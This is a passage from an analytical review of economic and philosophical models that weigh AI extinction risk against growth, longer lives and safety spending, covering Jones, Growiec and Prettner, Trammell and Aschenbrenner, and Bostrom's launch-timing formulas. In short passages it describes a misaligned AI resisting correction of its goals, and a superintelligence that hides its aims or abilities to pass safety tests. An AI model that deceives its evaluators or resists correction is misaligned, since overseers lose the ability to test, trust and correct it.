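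If the coefficient *γ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. For example, if *γ* is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, *ū* must be 7, so utility is 7 − 1/*c*. With today's consumption set to 1, utility is now 6. Doubling consumption three times raises it to 6.5, then 6.75, then 6.875. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is today. If *γ* is 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69, so utility has no upper limit.

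With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, Jones's planner makes these choices:

| Coefficient | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A 55-fold rise is about as large as the gap in living standards between the United States and the poorest countries. At a coefficient of 1, that rise is worth accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

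### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time risk of killing everyone when it is deployed. If people survive, it either raises growth from 2% a year to 10% or immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. Jones also considers AI that halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk his planner would accept.

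| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, a result Jones finds unappealing. With a coefficient of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth, but a lower death rate makes a huge difference.

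The calculation for a coefficient of 2 shows why. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1%, so the effective rate is 2%. With ordinary growth of 2%, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325. Infinite wealth removes the second term and leaves 350, so the planner can accept a risk of 25/350, or 7.1%. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate to 1.5%, which raises the much larger first term. With 10% growth, the future is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or about 458, and the planner can accept a risk of 29%.

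Jones explains that reductions in the death rate and extinction risk are measured in the same units. Extra wealth can raise utility only up to a limit, whereas fewer deaths from disease directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." With no discounting, someone who expects to live 100 years could accept a 50% chance of immediate death in return for a life expectancy of 200 years if they survived.

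But this depends heavily on how death rates change with age. In Jones's model they don't change, which is why halving them adds a century. Real death rates double about every seven years as people age, so halving them at every age would give each person only about seven more years. Someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of at most 15% for that, even with no discounting. Jones thinks an AI capable of producing 10% growth would surely reduce mortality too. But to justify the risks of 25% to 30% in his table, it would have to go a long way towards ending ageing.

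Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Anyone who takes an impersonal view would agree, since the 90% who survived could have descendants.

### A much lower tolerance for risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, reach far more cautious conclusions. They divide the path to disaster into four steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability *p*₁, and takes over important decisions with probability *p*₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If it is aligned at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The total probability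 of doom is:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step has a probability of 50%, the total probability is about 19%, but Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know the real probabilities. They ask what risk a planner should accept if AI takeover would raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

| Coefficient | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
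|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | About 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider a coefficient of 1.5 realistic because most studies of individual choices suggest a value above 1. At 1.5, if the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, their planner would practically never build the AI.

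With a coefficient of 2 in both models, Jones's planner accepts a risk thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. The differences in growth and discount rates are too small to explain the gap. Most of it comes from where each model sets zero utility. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a coefficient of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the most utility that any amount of wealth could bring, so AI could offer them almost nothing by making them richer.

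The same assumption makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. If it were worth six years of consumption, as Jones estimates, and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's baseline stayed the same, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's estimate is more credible because it is based on the value of life that policymakers use. Growiec and Prettner's requirement of almost perfect safety therefore results as much from their choice of zero as from risk aversion.

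Both papers also apply the coefficient far outside the range where anyone has measured it. No study has observed how people choose when they consume 55 times as much as they do today. Growiec and Prettner warn that their formula uses the same number for how people spread consumption over time and how willing they are to gamble with humanity's survival, two things that may be largely unrelated. The ceiling might also be higher if AI created valuable goods that nobody can buy now.

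Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their calculations. They argue that any other extinction risks AI might reduce, such as pandemics and asteroids, are tiny compared with the risk from AI itself. This is a weak answer to Jones, because the planner in his model benefits mainly from fewer ordinary deaths. The model's ordinary death rate is about 1% a year, far above any plausible background risk of extinction.

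### Discounting can work in either direction

In these models, caring more about the future can lower or raise the extinction risk people would accept, depending on what AI provides. Jones lowers his discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, so births increase the future's weight faster than impatience reduces it. At a coefficient of 2, this change lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

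Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this at a coefficient of 1 and not at 1.5. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% at a coefficient of 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% at 1.5. Patience increases the value of rapid growth if the benefit of riches has no ceiling, but mainly increases the value of surviving if it has one.

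Jones's 91% also depends on population growth. He keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. To show that endless growth isn't essential, he gives another example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who counts every year of life equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction to double lifespans.

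But if land or resources limited the population, people who lived longer would have to have fewer children. The number of people alive at any time would stay the same, so a planner who counted every life-year equally would see no benefit in longer lives and would accept no risk of extinction to get them. Jones's result therefore comes from having more people, which many supporters of life extension would not give as their reason for wanting it. Bostrom's formula for when to launch superintelligence avoids this problem by counting only people who are already alive.

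### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, society still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

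Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for the next decade would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. In his baseline case, the best amount is 15.8%. That figure relies on several assumptions:

- There is a 1% risk of extinction, which either happens or passes after ten years.
- Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
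- The coefficient of risk aversion is 2, and people discount the future by 1% a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

This spending lowers the risk only to 0.67%. If Jones also gives weight to a future population as large as today's, the best amount to spend rises to 29.5%.

To allow for uncertainty, he ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. On average, the simulations justified spending 8.1% of GDP. About 65% justified spending at least 1%, but 33% justified spending nothing.

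To approximate whether spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. The planner should spend something if the product is above 1. In the baseline case, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and the planner should spend nothing.

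The weakest number is the effectiveness of spending, because there are no data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones chose the ranges for his simulations himself, so the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is right. His case for spending more than people do now is stronger. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent worldwide on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That has probably risen a lot since, but 1% of American GDP is roughly $290 billion.

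Growiec and Prettner's own figures for willingness to pay are even higher. At a coefficient of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in their model grows by 30% a year, so after ten years people who gave up 87.5% of it would still consume about two and a half times as much as today. The figure is also the value of a guarantee of safety, which nobody can currently provide, so it is not an estimate of how much a government should spend on research that might fail.

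### When growth makes people safer

Both teams compare using risky AI with not using it, and assume that not using it carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this assumption is unrealistic if dangerous technologies already exist, in which case growth might reduce the total risk. Aschenbrenner published the first version of this argument alone in 2020, and the latest revision dates from January 2026.

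Growth can help in two ways. First, it can shorten people's exposure to state risks. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year and takes 100 years to pass. Humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage takes 50 years and the chance of survival rises to about 90%.

The second way is through wealth. As Jones's formula implies, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive is worth more to them. A rich society is therefore willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this to produce an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises at first and later falls, named after an economic theory that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper, explains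 that in Aschenbrenner's early version, faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still reduce the total risk, because there are fewer dangerous years before people can afford to make themselves safe.

For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk of extinction has to fall quickly enough. In the version Growiec and Prettner describe, that requires people to spend an ever larger share of output on safety, eventually almost all of it. Their consumption could still grow. If output grew a hundredfold while the share they consumed fell to a tenth of its earlier level, they would consume ten times as much.

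According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that extinction risk will fall. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, when new technology is a more plausible cause of the worst dangers. Buying fewer goods would not make a deadly virus harder to build. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later work answers part of this objection by letting technology raise the risk, but its conclusion still depends on safety measures that work against whatever people invent.

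Growth does not reduce transition risks in this way, and haste may make each experiment riskier. For faster growth to increase transition risk, the yearly hazard must rise more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, a condition quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper.

For example, suppose the yearly hazard rises with the square of the number of experiments. Doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total transition risk doubles. Suppose also that at the present pace, state risks add up to 10% and transition risks to 2.5%. Going twice as fast would make them 5% each and reduce the total from 12.5% to 10%. Going four times as fast would bring the total back to 12.5%, and any faster pace would be more dangerous than the present one.

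Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Nobody has measured how the risks of AI development change with its speed, so we don't know whether AI companies are moving faster or slower than the safest rate. If they are already moving faster, slowing down would reduce the total risk, much as it does in Ord's case where progress brings humanity's end forward.

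Growth would also not help if later technology were just as dangerous and no amount of spending could make it safer. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) specify that they mean "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all kinds of technology. A sudden advance in AI alone might create new dangers before people had developed defences against them.

### Uncertain risks and competing decision-makers

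The planners in these models know how large the risk is, but in reality nobody does. In Jones's first model with a coefficient of 1, a planner would run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk were 1% and would not run it at all if the risk were 2%. A planner who thought these two risk levels equally likely would run it for about seven and a half years and accept a total extinction risk of about 11%. This result comes from averaging the two possibilities, but a sensible planner would also want to find out which risk level was correct before starting.

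Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while researchers make it safer, but he leaves this option out of his 2023 calculations. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds the option of a pause. The original code contained an error, and in August 2025 the post's author reported that the corrected code shows that some pause is optimal in certain cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

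The assumption of a single planner is even less realistic. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it. In his formula with a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which is 2.5 for someone with half the average American consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. If AI offered 10% growth, the poorer person would want to use it at a 2% yearly risk, while the richer person would refuse even at 1%.

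By this reasoning, wealthy technology executives should be among the most cautious people. In his slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI will be unusually willing to take risks, or will feel forced to by competition. These people might also expect a larger share of the profits than the average person, or believe that the risk is lower. Whatever their reasons, everyone else would be exposed to the risk they accepted.

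Safety spending has the opposite problem, because whoever pays for it protects everybody. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker gives this as one reason why governments are likely to spend too little on extinction risks. Jones's approximation shows how severe the effect could be. If ten countries of equal size each counted only the benefits to their own citizens, the baseline result of 3 would fall to 0.3 for each country acting alone. None of them would spend anything, even though all ten would be better off if they paid together.

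## Extinction against death from ageing when only living people count

The planners in the economic models choose for society as a whole, and in several models the result depends on people not yet born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which began circulating in February 2026, Bostrom counts only people already alive. He asks when they should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them all and that about 170,000 of them die every day without it.

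Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation itself might kill them, but if it works, they gain many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much better life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Bostrom quantifies each of these factors in his models.

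### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Launching superintelligence either kills everyone immediately or ends ageing. If it ends ageing, people face a constant one-in-1,400 risk of death each year, so they live another 1,400 years on average. If the risk of extinction is *x*, launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%.

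Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the corresponding yearly hazard rates, launching is worthwhile when *x* is below 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% |
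| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

The limit therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence would end ageing or only delay it, and much less on how soon the treatments arrived. If survivors had to wait ten years for them, the limit would fall only to about 96%.

Who receives them matters more. If only one survivor in ten received them, average life expectancy would still rise at any extinction risk below about 77%, but nine people in ten would face that risk with no prospect of a longer life.

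The model also treats failure as instant death, which has a value of zero. Some critics fear worse outcomes, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher risk of misalignment than of extinction.

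### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They could wait while researchers make AI safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom uses these quantities to find the best date:

- *p*₀ is the risk of extinction if people launch today.
- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. If *g* is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.
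- *r* is the same rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − *g*), so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).
- *m*₀ is the hazard rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1400 or about 0.07% a year.

Someone who waits *t* years can expect to live this long:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest when the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when *p*₀e^(−*rt*)(*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁. Solving for *t* gives the best delay:

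*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results:

| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Someone who waits a year has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If the extinction risk is 50%, half of the people who die waiting would have died anyway, because the launch would have failed. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the extinction risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Progress of 1% a year reduces the risk by only half a point, so waiting is not worthwhile, but progress of 10% a year reduces it by five points, which is enough.

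With very fast progress, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, 7% or 8% a year in this case. Delays are much longer if AI starts out extremely dangerous. With a 95% initial risk and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years. If the initial risk is above 97% and research never reduces it, people should never launch.

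As long as safety improves, people who repeat the calculation each year won't postpone the launch forever. One critic worried that they would, because the model always counts whoever is alive at the time. But with progress of 10% a year, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to 19%, and the risk gets closer to that level every year.

The constant hazard rate is a bigger problem. An annual death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or just under 0.8% of the population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths among people now alive will come late in that period. Using today's death rate in the formula raises the 9.4-year delay to about 20 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age, but Bostrom's simple model clearly exaggerates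 how much people lose by waiting.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

A successful launch is worth 1,400 years when every year counts equally. At a discount rate of 3%, it is worth about 33 discounted years, and never launching is worth 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, down from 35 times as much, and the highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

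Bostrom then adds two more changes. Life after the launch might be twice as good as life now, and people might value each extra year less than the one before. For the second change he uses the formula for risk aversion that Jones applies to consumption, but applies it to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life. His formulas give these delays when the initial risk is 50%:

| Assumptions | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 90% |
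|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29 years | 11.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 1.5 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay. If a launch brings only longer life, most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, so discounting reduces it and makes people more cautious. If life also becomes much better, impatient people want the improvement sooner. With progress of 10% a year and life ten times as good, a 3% discount rate cuts the best delay from 9.1 years to 4.1.

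Better lives after the launch shorten the delay, but even if those lives were infinitely good, people who discount at 3% should still wait about 3.6 years in this case. A successful launch would then outweigh everything else for them, so they should choose the delay that gives them the best chance of reaching one.

Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion looks small. He takes a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics studies of how people value years of life. Someone with this coefficient would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years, but accept one offering 2.6 times as many. Without discounting, they would still take a 92% risk of death for the chance of 1,400 years of life. At a coefficient of 0.8, they would accept a risk of at most about 51%. At 1 or above, immediate death is infinitely bad in Bostrom's formula, so no risk of it is acceptable. Bostrom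 tests values only up to 0.35 and, like the economists, applies them far outside the range that anyone has measured.

### A short pause near the end

Before a superintelligent system exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have it, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects safety research to progress quickly at the start of a late pause and more slowly as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for some weeks or months, then 25% for about a year, 5% or 10% for several years, and finally 2%.

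For example, suppose the initial burst lasts four months and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls to about 33% in those four months and to 25% over the next year. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 13 years. If progress then slows to 5% a year, people who discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good should launch after these 16 months, accepting a 25% chance that everyone dies.

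Because the late pause is so productive, it can be worth hurrying to reach it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his examples, a system would normally be ready in five years, but the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

That result assumes that hurrying loses only the safety work people would have done in the skipped years. But the competition that speeds developers up could also make it harder for them to stop. Bostrom says the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. If it paused alone for 16 months, a competitor would probably catch up and could launch first. He lists many other ways pauses could go wrong.

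Waiting could also become more dangerous, because systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or worsen rivalries between countries. Bostrom finds that if the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

### Testing before launch

The models so far assume that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers a case where they don't. Here the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run a test. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

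By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk to 40%. People should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. The best plan is therefore to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, with no fixed date. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, people still wait a short time to benefit from the rapid early progress.

These tests can't separate fairly safe systems from quite dangerous ones. A system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row about 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk about half the time.

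The tests also assume that the AI isn't trying to pass them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or its intelligence. He says there is growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current systems are starting to develop this kind of awareness. If dangerous systems are better at passing tests, a run of good results could make people too confident.

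### Who would want to hurry

A single best date for humanity hides large differences between people. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 10% of it each year, then under the basic formula the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

Even that wait is probably too short for young people, again because of the constant hazard rate. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they lose very little by waiting until middle age. After 25 years of progress at 10% a year, the extinction risk would be 3.6%, and one more year would reduce it by 0.36 percentage points. That is more than a 45-year-old's annual risk of dying in a rich country, which is roughly 0.3%, so someone who is 20 now would gain from waiting at least 25 years.

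People who are poor, in pain or unhappy have more reason to hurry than others, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarian ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues these theories favour an earlier launch, since old and sick people are badly off and can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this does not fully make up for their lower life expectancy.

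Bostrom prefers to compare people by the total length of their lives rather than by how long they have lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time so far. This is a reply to the objection that old people are the lucky ones because they have already had long lives. In rich countries, if recent medical progress continues, people now aged around 80 would have the shortest total lives, while children would benefit from decades of better medicine. The "full cup" view, which Bostrom rejects, would make the best delay much longer.

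He also considers how much people care about each other. An old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Prioritising the badly off usually requires better-off people to give up money or a place in a queue. Here it would require the young to accept a higher risk of being killed. A prioritarian could reasonably object, because anyone who died at 20 in a failed launch would be among the worst-off people.

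### The same rule with humanity as the patient

Bostrom describes a simpler model, published by Binder in 2021, that weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting equals the background risk of extinction. If that background risk is *h* a year and the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of *r* a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

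This is almost the same as Bostrom's rule of launching when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The main difference is whose death counts against waiting. The table again assumes that the risk starts at 50% and that research removes 10% of it each year.

| Yearly hazard while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, a possible risk of human extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |
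| 1%, a government that fears being destroyed | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 2.5%, Bostrom's average person | 19% | 9.4 years |

People who want to maximise their own life expectancy would therefore accept about 20 times the risk that would be best for humanity's survival. The 0.1% background risk is only an illustration, and if the risk is lower, humanity should wait longer. But under Binder's rule, if the background risk never disappears, people should eventually launch, however slowly safety improves.

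### Consent and what people want

Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper. In his 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström argues that developers need people's informed consent before they expose everyone to such a danger. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

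The comparison with surgery is weakest here. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, and knows how earlier patients did. Building superintelligence would affect eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked, and it has never been done before. In the discussion that followed the paper, Bostrom answered that a patient also needs to know the risks and benefits before deciding, and that analysing them does not settle who should decide. That is fair, but it leaves open whether anyone may go ahead if most people refuse. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, since it would let older voters impose the gamble on younger ones.

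Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's models describe what people want. He thinks the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey evidence, though his view fits Pew's finding that most Americans would turn down treatment to live to 120. Someone could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, and that a longer life is better for them whether they want it or not. Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when it means accepting a large chance of killing everyone. He is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

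### Would it be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the extinction risk in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A critic on an online forum objected with the example of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simplest model, but nearly everyone would find it horrifying.

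Jones's model also treats the two cases alike. The critic adds that, for anyone who cares slightly about future generations, Bostrom's gamble is even worse than the certain killing, because the gamble may leave no survivors.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure concerns only life expectancy, and that he never called it acceptable. The simplest model leaves out diminishing value and how benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results were the same. Some people also care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. In the random killing, a few people would gain centuries of life while most would die, whereas a failed launch would affect everyone equally.

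The point about equality has some force, but the distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker, because launching superintelligence would be a deliberate act by people who knew the risk. The objection also applies to the more careful models. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who follows the formula has to explain why this is better than a plan that would certainly kill nearly a third of humanity.

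### What a little concern for descendants changes

Häggström says that the models leave out one of his actual preferences, his concern for people who will live after him. Bostrom's argument that concern for relatives cancels out applies only to people who are alive now, because future grandchildren don't yet exist to care about their grandparents in return.

Even modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the initial risk of extinction is 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If they launch when it is best for themselves, after 9.4 years, the risk is 19% and they can expect to live about 910 years. If they accept 819 years instead, they can wait almost 20 years, which cuts the risk to about 6%.

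It is less clear how much people do care. Some defenders of the paper point out that birth rates are falling and that governments spend far more on current voters than on preventing climate change. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about human extinction, they did not judge it uniquely bad. Critics answer that politicians and voters would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if all living people could expect happy lives. Both claims can be true, since people can care much less about their descendants than about themselves and still want humanity to continue. The calculation above requires only that they care a little.

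### Other ways to live longer

Medicine might let people escape ageing without superintelligence, in which case they would lose much less by waiting for it. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine or ten years does now. A reliable forecast of the breakthrough would be enough for people to change their plans.

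In the extreme case, ordinary medicine would bring the risk of death down to one in 1,400 a year. People would then have no reason to launch superintelligence to live longer, though they might still want the better quality of life. With an initial risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the best delay would rise from 6.7 years to about 14.

Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he works through many scenarios for safety research. His main results therefore treat superintelligence as the only way to avoid dying within a normal lifespan. The slow improvement in death rates somewhat supports this assumption. But narrower AI might speed up medicine without the full risk of superintelligence, as Hassabis hopes to do with drug design. Bostrom replied that this possibility is another reason for any pause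 to come as late as possible, when AI would be most useful to medical researchers.

Another alternative is cryonics, which means cooling a person's body or brain to a very low temperature soon after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its supporters point out that someone preserved this way might still benefit from superintelligence that arrived long after they died. With all years counting equally, an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It would rise to about 17 years if everyone who died before the launch had a 50% chance of being revived after a successful one.

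Bostrom agrees that better cryonics would make it reasonable to wait longer. He thinks there is at least a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. No one has ever revived a preserved person, so the 50% is only an illustration. Cryonics also can't help people who die where nobody can preserve them, which today is almost everywhere.

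### What Bostrom says he is not claiming

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In his introduction to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had also planned to analyse the best timing from an impersonal view, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

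Bostrom told critics that he was not arguing for the person-affecting view and would not necessarily endorse it, all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, so its implications are worth working out. Philosophers often study one assumption at a time, and he had done the same with the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*.

Häggström says these disclaimers let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then deny recommending it, and that a researcher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first. He especially fears that policymakers will use the calculation, and thinks it could encourage Amodei to go faster. Bostrom's paper does sometimes omit its conditions. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count, and its phrase "swift to harbor, slow to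 berth" sounds like advice.

The two copies in circulation are both labelled version 1.0 but differ slightly. The one on Bostrom's website says "it becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The one posted for discussion says only that this "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend because the result depends on treatments nobody has developed and risks nobody has measured.

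## Proposals to stop or slow before superintelligence

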